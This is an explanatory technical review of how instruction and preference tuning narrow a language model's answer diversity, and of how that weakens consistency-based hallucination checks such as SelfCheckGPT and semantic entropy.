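# Reduced output diversity after preference tuning and its effect on consistency-based hallucination detection

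## How consistency checks work and how chat models are trained

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. They produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. Consistency checks are a popular way to detect hallucinations without consulting outside sources or looking inside the model. They ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the answers contradict each other, the model is probably hallucinating.

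After a model's first round of training, developers usually tune it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers before releasing it. This tuning tends to make the model give fewer different answers. A tuned model may then give the same wrong answer every time, so a consistency check would find no disagreement. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much this weakens the checks, and their results conflict.

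### Sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns every token i in its vocabulary a number z_i, the token's logit. A formula known as the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. One complete run is a sample, and two samples from the same prompt can differ. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

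T is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature (T) sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the order of the tokens by probability never changes. As T approaches 0, the software picks the top token every time, and repeated runs give the same text. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) describes a second use of T, called temperature scaling. After training, one can fit T on held-out questions to bring an over-confident model's probabilities closer to its real accuracy. This also leaves the most likely answer unchanged.

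### From base model to chat model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, was pre-trained on a main set of 6 trillion tokens and then on a further 100 billion in a shorter second phase. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

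The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model to predict good answers to example prompts, using the same next-token method as before. The conversational version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.2 million such examples.

Preference tuning then works with judgments about which answers are better. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

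1. Fine-tune the model on example answers, as above.
2. Collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them with a score.
3. Let the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Human raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

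Reward models are hard to train well, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and a poor one undermines the last step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The developer takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The Olmo 3 developers used roughly 200,000 pairs for their reasoning model and 260,000 for their conversational one.

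The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. The reward comes from the checker instead of a model of human preferences. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and credits each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that this training has stayed largely within formal subjects and has carried over poorly to open-ended questions.

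A chat model is a base model that has gone through instruction tuning and, usually, preference tuning. The training stages and their order vary considerably. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers another open model family, reports starting reinforcement learning directly from the SFT checkpoints and applying DPO afterward. An experimental Olmo 3 line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning to the base model and skips SFT and DPO.

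A difference between a base model and its finished chat version could come from any training stage in between. To tell which stage caused it, a researcher needs a saved copy of the model after each one. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracked the change stage by stage for the base models OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers had published such copies. For Qwen3 8B, it compared only the first and last versions.

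### SelfCheckGPT

For example, a user might ask a model for the capital of Australia. The right answer is Canberra (Y), and two tempting wrong answers are Sydney (X) and Melbourne (Z). The model answers Sydney, and the user wants to know whether to trust that answer.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a check that needs nothing but the model's text output. Its best-performing version runs as follows:

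1. Generate the answer under test at temperature 0.
2. Generate N further answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. The authors used N = 20.
3. Take each sentence of the first answer and, for each of the N samples, ask a language model whether the sample supports that sentence.
4. Score a "Yes" as 0, a "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the samples.

The score for sentence i is S(i) = (1/N) Σ_n x_i^n, where x_i^n is the 0, 1 or 0.5 from sample n. Suppose the original answer, X, is wrong, and that 10 of the 20 samples give X, 6 give Y and 4 give Z. The ten that give X each score 0 and the other ten each score 1, so S(i) is 0.5. If all 20 samples give X, S(i) is 0, the same score a right answer would get if every sample repeated it.

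The SelfCheckGPT paper tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. All 1,908 sentences were labelled by hand, and about 73% contained some error. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of erroneous sentences, here 72.96 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.42, against 87.51 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Both scores are high partly because the random baseline is high. On the harder task of finding badly wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, random guessing scored 29.72 and SelfCheckGPT 53.19. These results come from one generating model and one kind of text, and the paper lists the narrow subject matter as a limitation.

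### Semantic entropy

Counting disagreements is harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, address this by measuring the spread over meanings instead of strings. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94 over the three strings and falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are counted as one.

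The procedure has three steps. First, sample M answers to the question. Second, sort them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Third, compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the combined probability of the answers in group c. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It sets p(c) to the fraction of samples in group c.

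In the running example, let ten samples split into five X, three Y and two Z. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. If all ten samples give X there is a single group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the entropy is 0. The formula takes in the sizes of the groups and nothing else, so ten X's and ten Y's get the same score.

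The grouping step needs a model to decide which answers belong together. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. On 300 hand-labelled answers, it agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5. Both models can make mistakes. For example, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one chat model gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping model put these in separate groups, so the check wrongly flagged the answer.

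A second source of error is the small number of samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the counting version with ten samples underestimates entropy on average, compared with an estimate from 100 samples, because rare answers often don't appear. In the example, if the model gives Y 5% of the time and X otherwise, ten samples contain no Y with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so an entropy of 0 does not show that the model never produces the right answer.

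The sampling settings can also hide alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues sampled their ten answers at temperature 1. At each step, they kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, up to a maximum of 50. When one token holds at least 90% of the probability, no other token can appear.

### AUROC

To compare detectors, most researchers in this area use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading: pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the detector rates the wrong one as more suspect. A perfect detector gets 1, and a coin flip gets 0.5. (Kuhn and colleagues print this definition with right and wrong swapped, evidently a slip.)

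Suppose a model answers four questions, two wrongly and two correctly. The wrong answers have semantic entropies of 1.03 and 0.61, and the correct ones have 0.33 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in all four pairings of a wrong answer with a correct one, so the AUROC is 1. If the model instead repeats the second wrong answer in every sample, that answer's entropy drops to 0. This is below the correct answer at 0.33 and tied with the one at 0, and a tie counts as half. The total is then 2.5 out of 4, so one repeated error lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.625.

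Kuhn and colleagues ran their check on pre-trained OPT models, which are base models. With 30 billion parameters and ten samples per question, the check scored 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues used chat models (LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct) and averaged 0.790 across five datasets. On the same datasets, entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698.

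The two studies used different questions, answer lengths, entropy estimators and ways of marking answers as correct, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.79 is not a reliable comparison of base and chat models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, adds that software bugs made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

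### The assumption that wrong answers scatter

Both checks assume that wrong answers come from near-arbitrary guesses and so vary across samples, while right answers agree. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned the footballer many times puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model's choice is close to arbitrary and the next sample will probably contain a different one.

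Kuhn and colleagues found some direct evidence that a model's answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the gap was much narrower, 1.77 against 1.27. Since every question yields at least one meaning, an average of 1.77 implies that all ten samples meant the same thing on at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions. This was a base model, so tuning cannot fully explain why wrong answers are sometimes consistent.

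Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to detecting what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. In the University of Oxford's news release (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

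"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" argues that arbitrary errors are a principal category of error. One of the rival detectors it tested, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, can in principle also detect consistent errors, yet semantic entropy had a higher AUROC, 0.790 against 0.687. That is reasonable evidence for the models tested, but they date from 2023, and the tests left out the datasets' supporting passages to provoke more errors. The result also doesn't show how the balance between arbitrary and consistent errors shifts when a developer tunes a model harder. The tests count every wrong answer, arbitrary or not, so each error that a model repeats in all its samples lowers the measured AUROC.

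## What diversity a model loses between its base and chat versions

A consistency check can catch a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives a different one. Many researchers have found that chat models produce less varied output than their base versions. But most studied stories, brainstorming or simulated customers, and measured variety in ways that suited those uses. Some of these measures have little to do with whether a model gives different answers to the same question.

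### Wording, answers and token probabilities

Variety of wording is how many different texts a model produces for one prompt. Answer diversity is how many different answers those texts contain, regardless of phrasing. Token entropy is the spread of the next-token probabilities within a single answer, usually averaged over its tokens.

Each of the three can change while the other two stay the same. The table shows how four imaginary models answer the question about Australia's capital, counting each word or punctuation mark as one token.

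| Imaginary model | What it writes | Wordings | Answers | Token entropy (nats per token) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "It's Sydney." or "That's Sydney.", equally often | 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| More wordings | "It's" or "That's", then "Sydney, I'm", then "sure." or "certain.", both choices even | 4 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| More answers | "It's Sydney." or "It's Canberra.", equally often | 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
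| Lower token entropy | "It's Sydney." 80% of the time, "That's Sydney." 20% | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |

The starting model makes one even choice between two tokens, which has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, or 0.23 per token when averaged over three tokens. The model with four wordings makes two such choices in six tokens, so its average is the same. Semantic entropy rises above 0 only for the model with two answers, so a check based on it would treat the model with four wordings as completely certain.

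In real models, next-token entropy, text diversity and answer diversity tend to move together. The entropy over whole texts equals the sum of the next-token entropies in each text, averaged over texts, so sharper next-token probabilities must make the text less varied unless responses also get longer. Answer diversity can stay the same if tuning removes only alternative wordings, such as openings other than "It's", and keeps the alternatives to "Sydney" as the answer.

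### Lower token entropy

Later papers often cite Kirk and colleagues (2024) as early evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), that study found that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. It found no meaningful difference on instruction following. A consistency check depends only on variety among outputs for a single prompt.

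Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Each model continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times at temperature 1. At every step, Mohammadi computed the entropy of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. This entropy, which can be at most log2(5) = 2.32 bits, averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, a large gap compared with the standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.12 across completions. However, the comparison uses only one open-ended creative prompt and five tokens per step.

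A model with such low token entropy can still give different answers, because a single open choice at the right token is enough to produce two, as with "It's Sydney" and "It's Canberra" above. Only a model with no token entropy at all is limited to one text. Mohammadi therefore goes too far in concluding that the low-entropy model is "incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs".

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tracked the loss of diversity through the training stages. They applied SFT to three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, and to Llama-7B, using about 100,000 preferred answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They then made two separate versions of each SFT model, one with DPO and one with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They measured perplexity on the models' own outputs. Perplexity is the exponential of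 the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 6 corresponds to an even choice among six tokens.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After SFT and PPO | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

Perplexity fell at every training stage, by 5% to 13% in total. Most of the drop came during SFT for the smallest and largest Pythia models, and during preference tuning for the middle one. The prompts were unfinished sentences chosen to provoke toxic text, and the sampling temperature was 0.5, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change on factual questions than to its size.

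### Fewer answers to open-ended requests

Mohammadi also asked both Llama-2 models to invent 100 customers, one at a time, which is a closer measure of answer diversity. The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers covered six types and were all between 28 and 35.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in variety between stories written by base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Every story began "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels. The gap grew with model size because larger base models wrote more varied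 stories and larger chat models wrote less varied ones. Asking a chat model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one go, raised the entropy but did not close the gap.

We can't learn much about factual errors from either result. A story has no correct main character, so a lack of variety in characters doesn't show whether a chat model would repeat a wrong date.

### Liu's count of answers to factual questions

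In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted answer groups on questions that have right answers. The key measure is the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all samples fall into one group. When that happens, semantic entropy is 0, so the check can't distinguish correct answers from hallucinations.

Liu is an independent researcher, and the preprint dates from March 2026. The main comparison uses the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1, in at most 40 tokens. All the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form. For Zephyr and Tulu-3, Liu could also test the saved copies that developers had published after each training stage. Zephyr started from Mistral-7B and went through SFT and then DPO. Tulu-3 started from Llama-3.1-8B and went through SFT, then DPO and reinforcement learning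 with checkable rewards.

| Model | Training | Single-cluster rate | Average groups in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chat | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Chat | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
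| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu-3) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu-3) | SFT, DPO and checkable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The drop for Qwen3-14B is very large, far larger than for any other model in the table. Based on these numbers, a developer using a consistency check on the chat version of Mistral-7B would almost never see all ten answers to a question match.

A high single-cluster rate isn't always bad, because samples should agree when the model knows the answer. In Liu's example of a single-cluster question, about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers correctly say that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. The rate measures how often the check returns 0. To judge the harm, one would also need to know how many of the answers in those cases were wrong.

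### How the grouping method changes the count

Liu groups answers by comparing their two-character sequences. The similarity of two answers is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 go into the same group, and groups with a member in common merge.

Sequence overlap is a poor measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and "The capital of Australia is Canberra." share 26 of 41 sequences, a similarity of 0.63, so they would count as one answer. "Sydney." has a similarity of only 0.18 to the full sentence about Sydney, so those two would count as different answers. The method can therefore miss real disagreement or report disagreement where there is none, and the balance between these errors will depend on how a model phrases its answers. For example, chat models that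 open every answer with the same restatement of the question would look more uniform than they are.

Liu also grouped the answers by other methods, and the results differed widely. On the full set of 790 questions, letter overlap gave a single-cluster rate of 40%, while comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, gave 79%. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, letter overlap gave 1.0% on 200 questions, while embeddings gave 78% on 50 of them and a second embedding model gave 92%. Liu treats the two high rates as independent confirmation of each other, but the correlation between the two embedding models' group counts was only 0.033. A low correlation isn't surprising when most questions have only one group, but it does mean that neither embedding model can reliably identify the affected questions.

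The method closest to the one Kuhn and colleagues used for semantic entropy, in which two answers match if each implies the other, put all the answers to a question in one group much less often. For the chat version of Qwen3-14B, Liu found rates of 6.0%, 6.5% and 9.0% with three sizes of grouping model, compared with 28.5% for letter overlap on the same 200 questions. Liu argues that these grouping models separate answers that mean the same thing but add different details. This is plausible, and the BSkyB example showed the same kind of mistake. But a working check relies on its own grouping model, including any mistakes it makes, so 6% to 9% is the better estimate of how often a standard semantic entropy check would return 0 for this model. Liu didn't run the base model with this method, so the size of the drop in diversity from base to chat is unknown by this measure.

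The main text and the appendix also contradict each other on the similarity threshold. In the main text, the single-cluster rate for letter overlap rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. In the appendix, it falls from 59% at 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. Only the appendix can be right, since raising the threshold can split clusters but never merge them.

### How answer length changes the count

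The 40-token limit matters too. On the first 50 questions, Liu let the chat version of Qwen3-14B write longer answers, still grouping by letter overlap:

| Token limit | Average words per answer | Single-cluster rate | Average groups in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.9 | 32% | 3.02 |
| 100 | 68.8 | 10% | 7.46 |
| 200 | 115.2 | 8% | 8.30 |

The answers averaged 26.9 words, close to the most that 40 tokens can hold, so the limit probably cut off many of them before they got far past a standard opening. With room to finish, the chat model produced almost as many groups as its base version had in the main comparison. Some of this increase is an artefact, as Liu acknowledges, because two long texts with the same message usually share a smaller proportion of their letter sequences than two short ones. The short answers therefore probably exaggerate the loss of diversity, while the long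 ones probably understate it. Liu also writes that five questions stayed single-cluster at all three lengths, which is impossible if only 8% of the 50 questions, or four, did so at 200 tokens.

For 200 tokens, Liu's abstract gives a single-cluster rate of 33.5%, against 0% for the base model. The 33.5% is for the chat version of Mistral-7B on 200 questions, with answers grouped by embeddings at a similarity threshold of 0.85. The rate depends heavily on that threshold and is 61.5% at 0.80 and 14.0% at 0.90. The 0% comes from letter overlap, and Liu gives no base-model result for embeddings, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show an effect of tuning. The 33.5% also doesn't conflict with the 8%, which is for another model and another grouping method.

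Liu also varied the temperature, which changed the rate without removing the effect.

### Which training stage causes the loss

In the abstract, Liu attributes the loss to DPO and not to SFT. This is based on the Zephyr models, where the single-cluster rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO. With 200 questions, those rates correspond to zero, three and eight questions, so the increase after DPO comes from only five questions. The average number of clusters is a steadier measure because every question contributes to it. It fell by about the same amount at each stage, 0.64 at SFT and 0.63 at DPO, and both drops were statistically significant.

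Tulu-3 fits the claim even less well. Its average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT, then rose to 9.31 after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, leaving the finished model statistically indistinguishable from its base version. The number of single-cluster questions rose from zero to one. Liu counts this as a second case of DPO reducing diversity, but one question is too little evidence, especially since the average rose after SFT. Qwen3-14B is the only model with a large drop, but its developers haven't published an SFT-only copy, so nobody can say which stage caused it.

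Other studies also differ on which training stage reduces diversity most. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Karouzos and colleagues (2026) in which some model families lost most of their diversity during SFT and others during DPO. The perplexity results for Pythia are similarly mixed within a single family.

Liu also measured token entropy on the Zephyr line, using the ten most likely tokens at each step. It fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. Here DPO does account for most of the loss. Token entropy fell further than answer diversity in this model line. Zephyr kept 66% of its token entropy and 86% of its groups, as the average number of groups went from 9.28 to 8.01. This is the reverse of Liu's interpretation, which is that the model keeps 66% of its token entropy while the variety of its answers collapses.

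### Whether the base model's variety means uncertainty

Qwen3-14B's base version gave 9.26 groups in ten samples, so nearly every answer was different. The model could be guessing because it doesn't know the answer, or drifting off the question, as base models tend to do. Liu writes that the base model's answers were meaningful and not random text, but bases this on reading some of them and gives no count. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs in their setting are low quality or off topic.

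Results from Kuhn and colleagues' base model suggest that drifting is at least part of the explanation. On trivia questions, its ten samples averaged fewer than four meanings even when it was wrong. The questions, model and grouping method were different from Liu's, but it seems unlikely that Liu's much newer base model is really so much less certain.

The distinction matters because a consistency check works by comparing scores across questions. Qwen3-14B's base version had an average semantic entropy of 2.158, close to the maximum of ln 10 = 2.303 for ten samples. If nearly every question scores close to the maximum, the check can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than if every question scored 0, so losing that kind of variety would not make the check worse.

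The SFT version of Mistral-7B has learned to answer questions and still produced 8.63 groups, compared with the base model's 9.28. This is Liu's best evidence that the base model's diversity isn't mostly rambling. It would be convincing with a better grouping method, but grouping by letter overlap can easily split ten paraphrases of one answer into eight or nine groups.

### The effect of the chat template

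Developers tune chat models on text with a fixed layout, called the chat template, in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat software adds this template to every message automatically. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the loss of diversity comes from the template by giving the same chat models the same requests, once inside the full template and once as a bare instruction.

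They used five models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and nine tasks. On six of the tasks, each model answered 512 prompts ten times at temperature 1, and the researchers measured the average distance between the embeddings of the ten answers. On the other three, they asked for 1,024 news stories, travel tips or book recommendations and computed the entropy of the topics or titles. Removing the template raised diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with factual answers, is the most relevant of the nine:

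| Model | With template | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.156 | 0.212 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.425 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.120 | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.428 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.190 | 0.317 |

The distance nearly doubled for Qwen2.5 and Mistral with no change to their weights. A version of Tulu-3 trained with SFT but not preference tuning gave the most varied outputs of the five models even with its template, consistent with its high group counts in Liu's study.

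Yun and colleagues then tested which part of the template was responsible. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones in the same layout recovered little diversity. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" recovered somewhat more, but only the bare instruction recovered most of it. The template also lowered token entropy, particularly early in the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned during tuning to treat the layout as a cue, and so commits to a narrow range of answers from the start. Their training experiment supports this. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with SFT on identical data with and without the markers. On Natural Questions, the model trained with the markers scored 0.499 when prompted with its template, while the model trained without them scored 0.716.

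Embedding distance doesn't distinguish a change in wording from a change in answer, so these numbers don't measure how many different factual claims the outputs contained. Without its template, the model is also outside the conditions its developers trained it for, and it may ramble as a base model does. In the same experiment, the SFT model with markers solved 39% of a set of grade-school math problems with its template and 24% without it. Some of the variety recovered by removing the template is therefore probably noise.

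The result still complicates any comparison between base and chat models. Researchers normally prompt a base model with plain text and a chat model with its template, so the two differ in both prompt and training. Liu didn't vary the template in any test, so it may account for part of Qwen3-14B's drop. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mohammadi ran the sentence about Steve without a template and the chat model still had lower token entropy than the base model.

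### Tuning that moves diversity toward a target

Skobelev and colleagues dispute the idea that tuning always reduces diversity. They compare the variety of a model's answers with a target, such as the spread of answers in a human population. They measure variety with the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three survey options, then C = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that splits 80%, 10% and 10% has C = 0.66. The ratio R of the model's C to the target's is then 1.74, and any value above 1 means that the model is too uniform. A model that picks each option equally often has C = 0.33 and R = 0.88, so it is too varied.

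For a single next-token choice, they show that the expected ratio after training on a limited sample is

E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

Here p is the target distribution, V is the variance of the model's probabilities across repeated training runs, and b is the gap between the model's average probabilities and the target. The first two terms in the brackets are never negative, so they push toward less varied output. The third can have either sign, and is negative when the model's average gives too little probability to the target's most common options, as with the evenly split model above. So training error alone doesn't determine whether a model's output is too uniform or too varied. They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) is a standard measure of how badly the model q predicts text drawn from the target p. The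 model's diversity therefore has to approach the target's as its predictions improve.

They tested this by training four small instruction-tuned models further on answers from three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them toward the target of 1 from both directions.

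This is good evidence that SFT doesn't inherently destroy diversity, and it fits the small losses in some of Liu's SFT models. It covers only SFT, and the researchers accept that preference tuning can reduce diversity in ways that more data won't fix. Their target also differs from what a consistency check needs. A survey question has a real spread of answers to imitate, whereas the example answers to a factual question will nearly all agree. A model that matched those examples perfectly would answer each factual question the same way every time, even when it had learned the wrong answer.

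## Why preference tuning concentrates probability on few answers

Instruction tuning moves a model toward the spread of answers in its training examples, while preference tuning moves it toward the answers that score best. As a result, an answer that scores only slightly higher than the others can end up with almost all of the probability. The size of the effect depends mainly on the gap in scores and on a number the developer chooses.

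### The formula for the tuned model

RLHF starts from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Training on reward alone would drive the model to a single top-scoring answer, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference. For a given prompt, training maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer, and π_ref(y) and π(y) are its probabilities under the reference model and the tuned model. The reward model's score for the answer is r(y), and E_π is the average over answers drawn from the tuned model. The penalty KL(π‖π_ref) equals Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty.

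The best possible tuned model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / W

where W is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = ln π*(y) + ln W, and substitute this into the objective. The objective becomes

β ln W − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is 0 only when π = π*, so π* is the maximizer.

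The formula has the same form as the softmax, with the reward in place of the logit and β in place of the temperature, except that it works on whole answers and multiplies each one by its reference probability. For two answers a and b, it gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the lower-reward one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With a gap of 1, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Developers tend to use small values. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1 for RLHF and DPO. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten.

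### The formula applied to the Australia question

Suppose the reference model, asked for Australia's capital, answers Sydney 50% of the time, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 20%. The Sydney answers sound more assured, and raters who don't check the facts prefer them to either of the other answers 70% of the time. The raters have no preference between Canberra and Melbourne.

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that raters prefer a to b at exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). A 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so tuning multiplies the odds for Sydney by (7/3)^(1/β).

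| β | Odds for X multiplied by | X | Y | Z | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

(At β = 1, Sydney's share equals the raters' 70% only because Sydney started with exactly half of the probability.)

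At β = 0.1, all ten samples in a consistency check would almost always give the same wrong answer. The samples would not show that the reference model was unsure or that three in ten raters disagreed with the majority.

The formula has the same effect when raters prefer the right answer. If they had preferred Canberra 70% of the time, its probability would have risen from 0.3 to 0.9995 at β = 0.1. Accuracy would improve, but the entropy would be close to 0, as it is when they prefer the wrong answer.

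### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model all but ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. A model trained only on the reward, with no KL penalty, gives that answer every time, because any other choice lowers the average reward.

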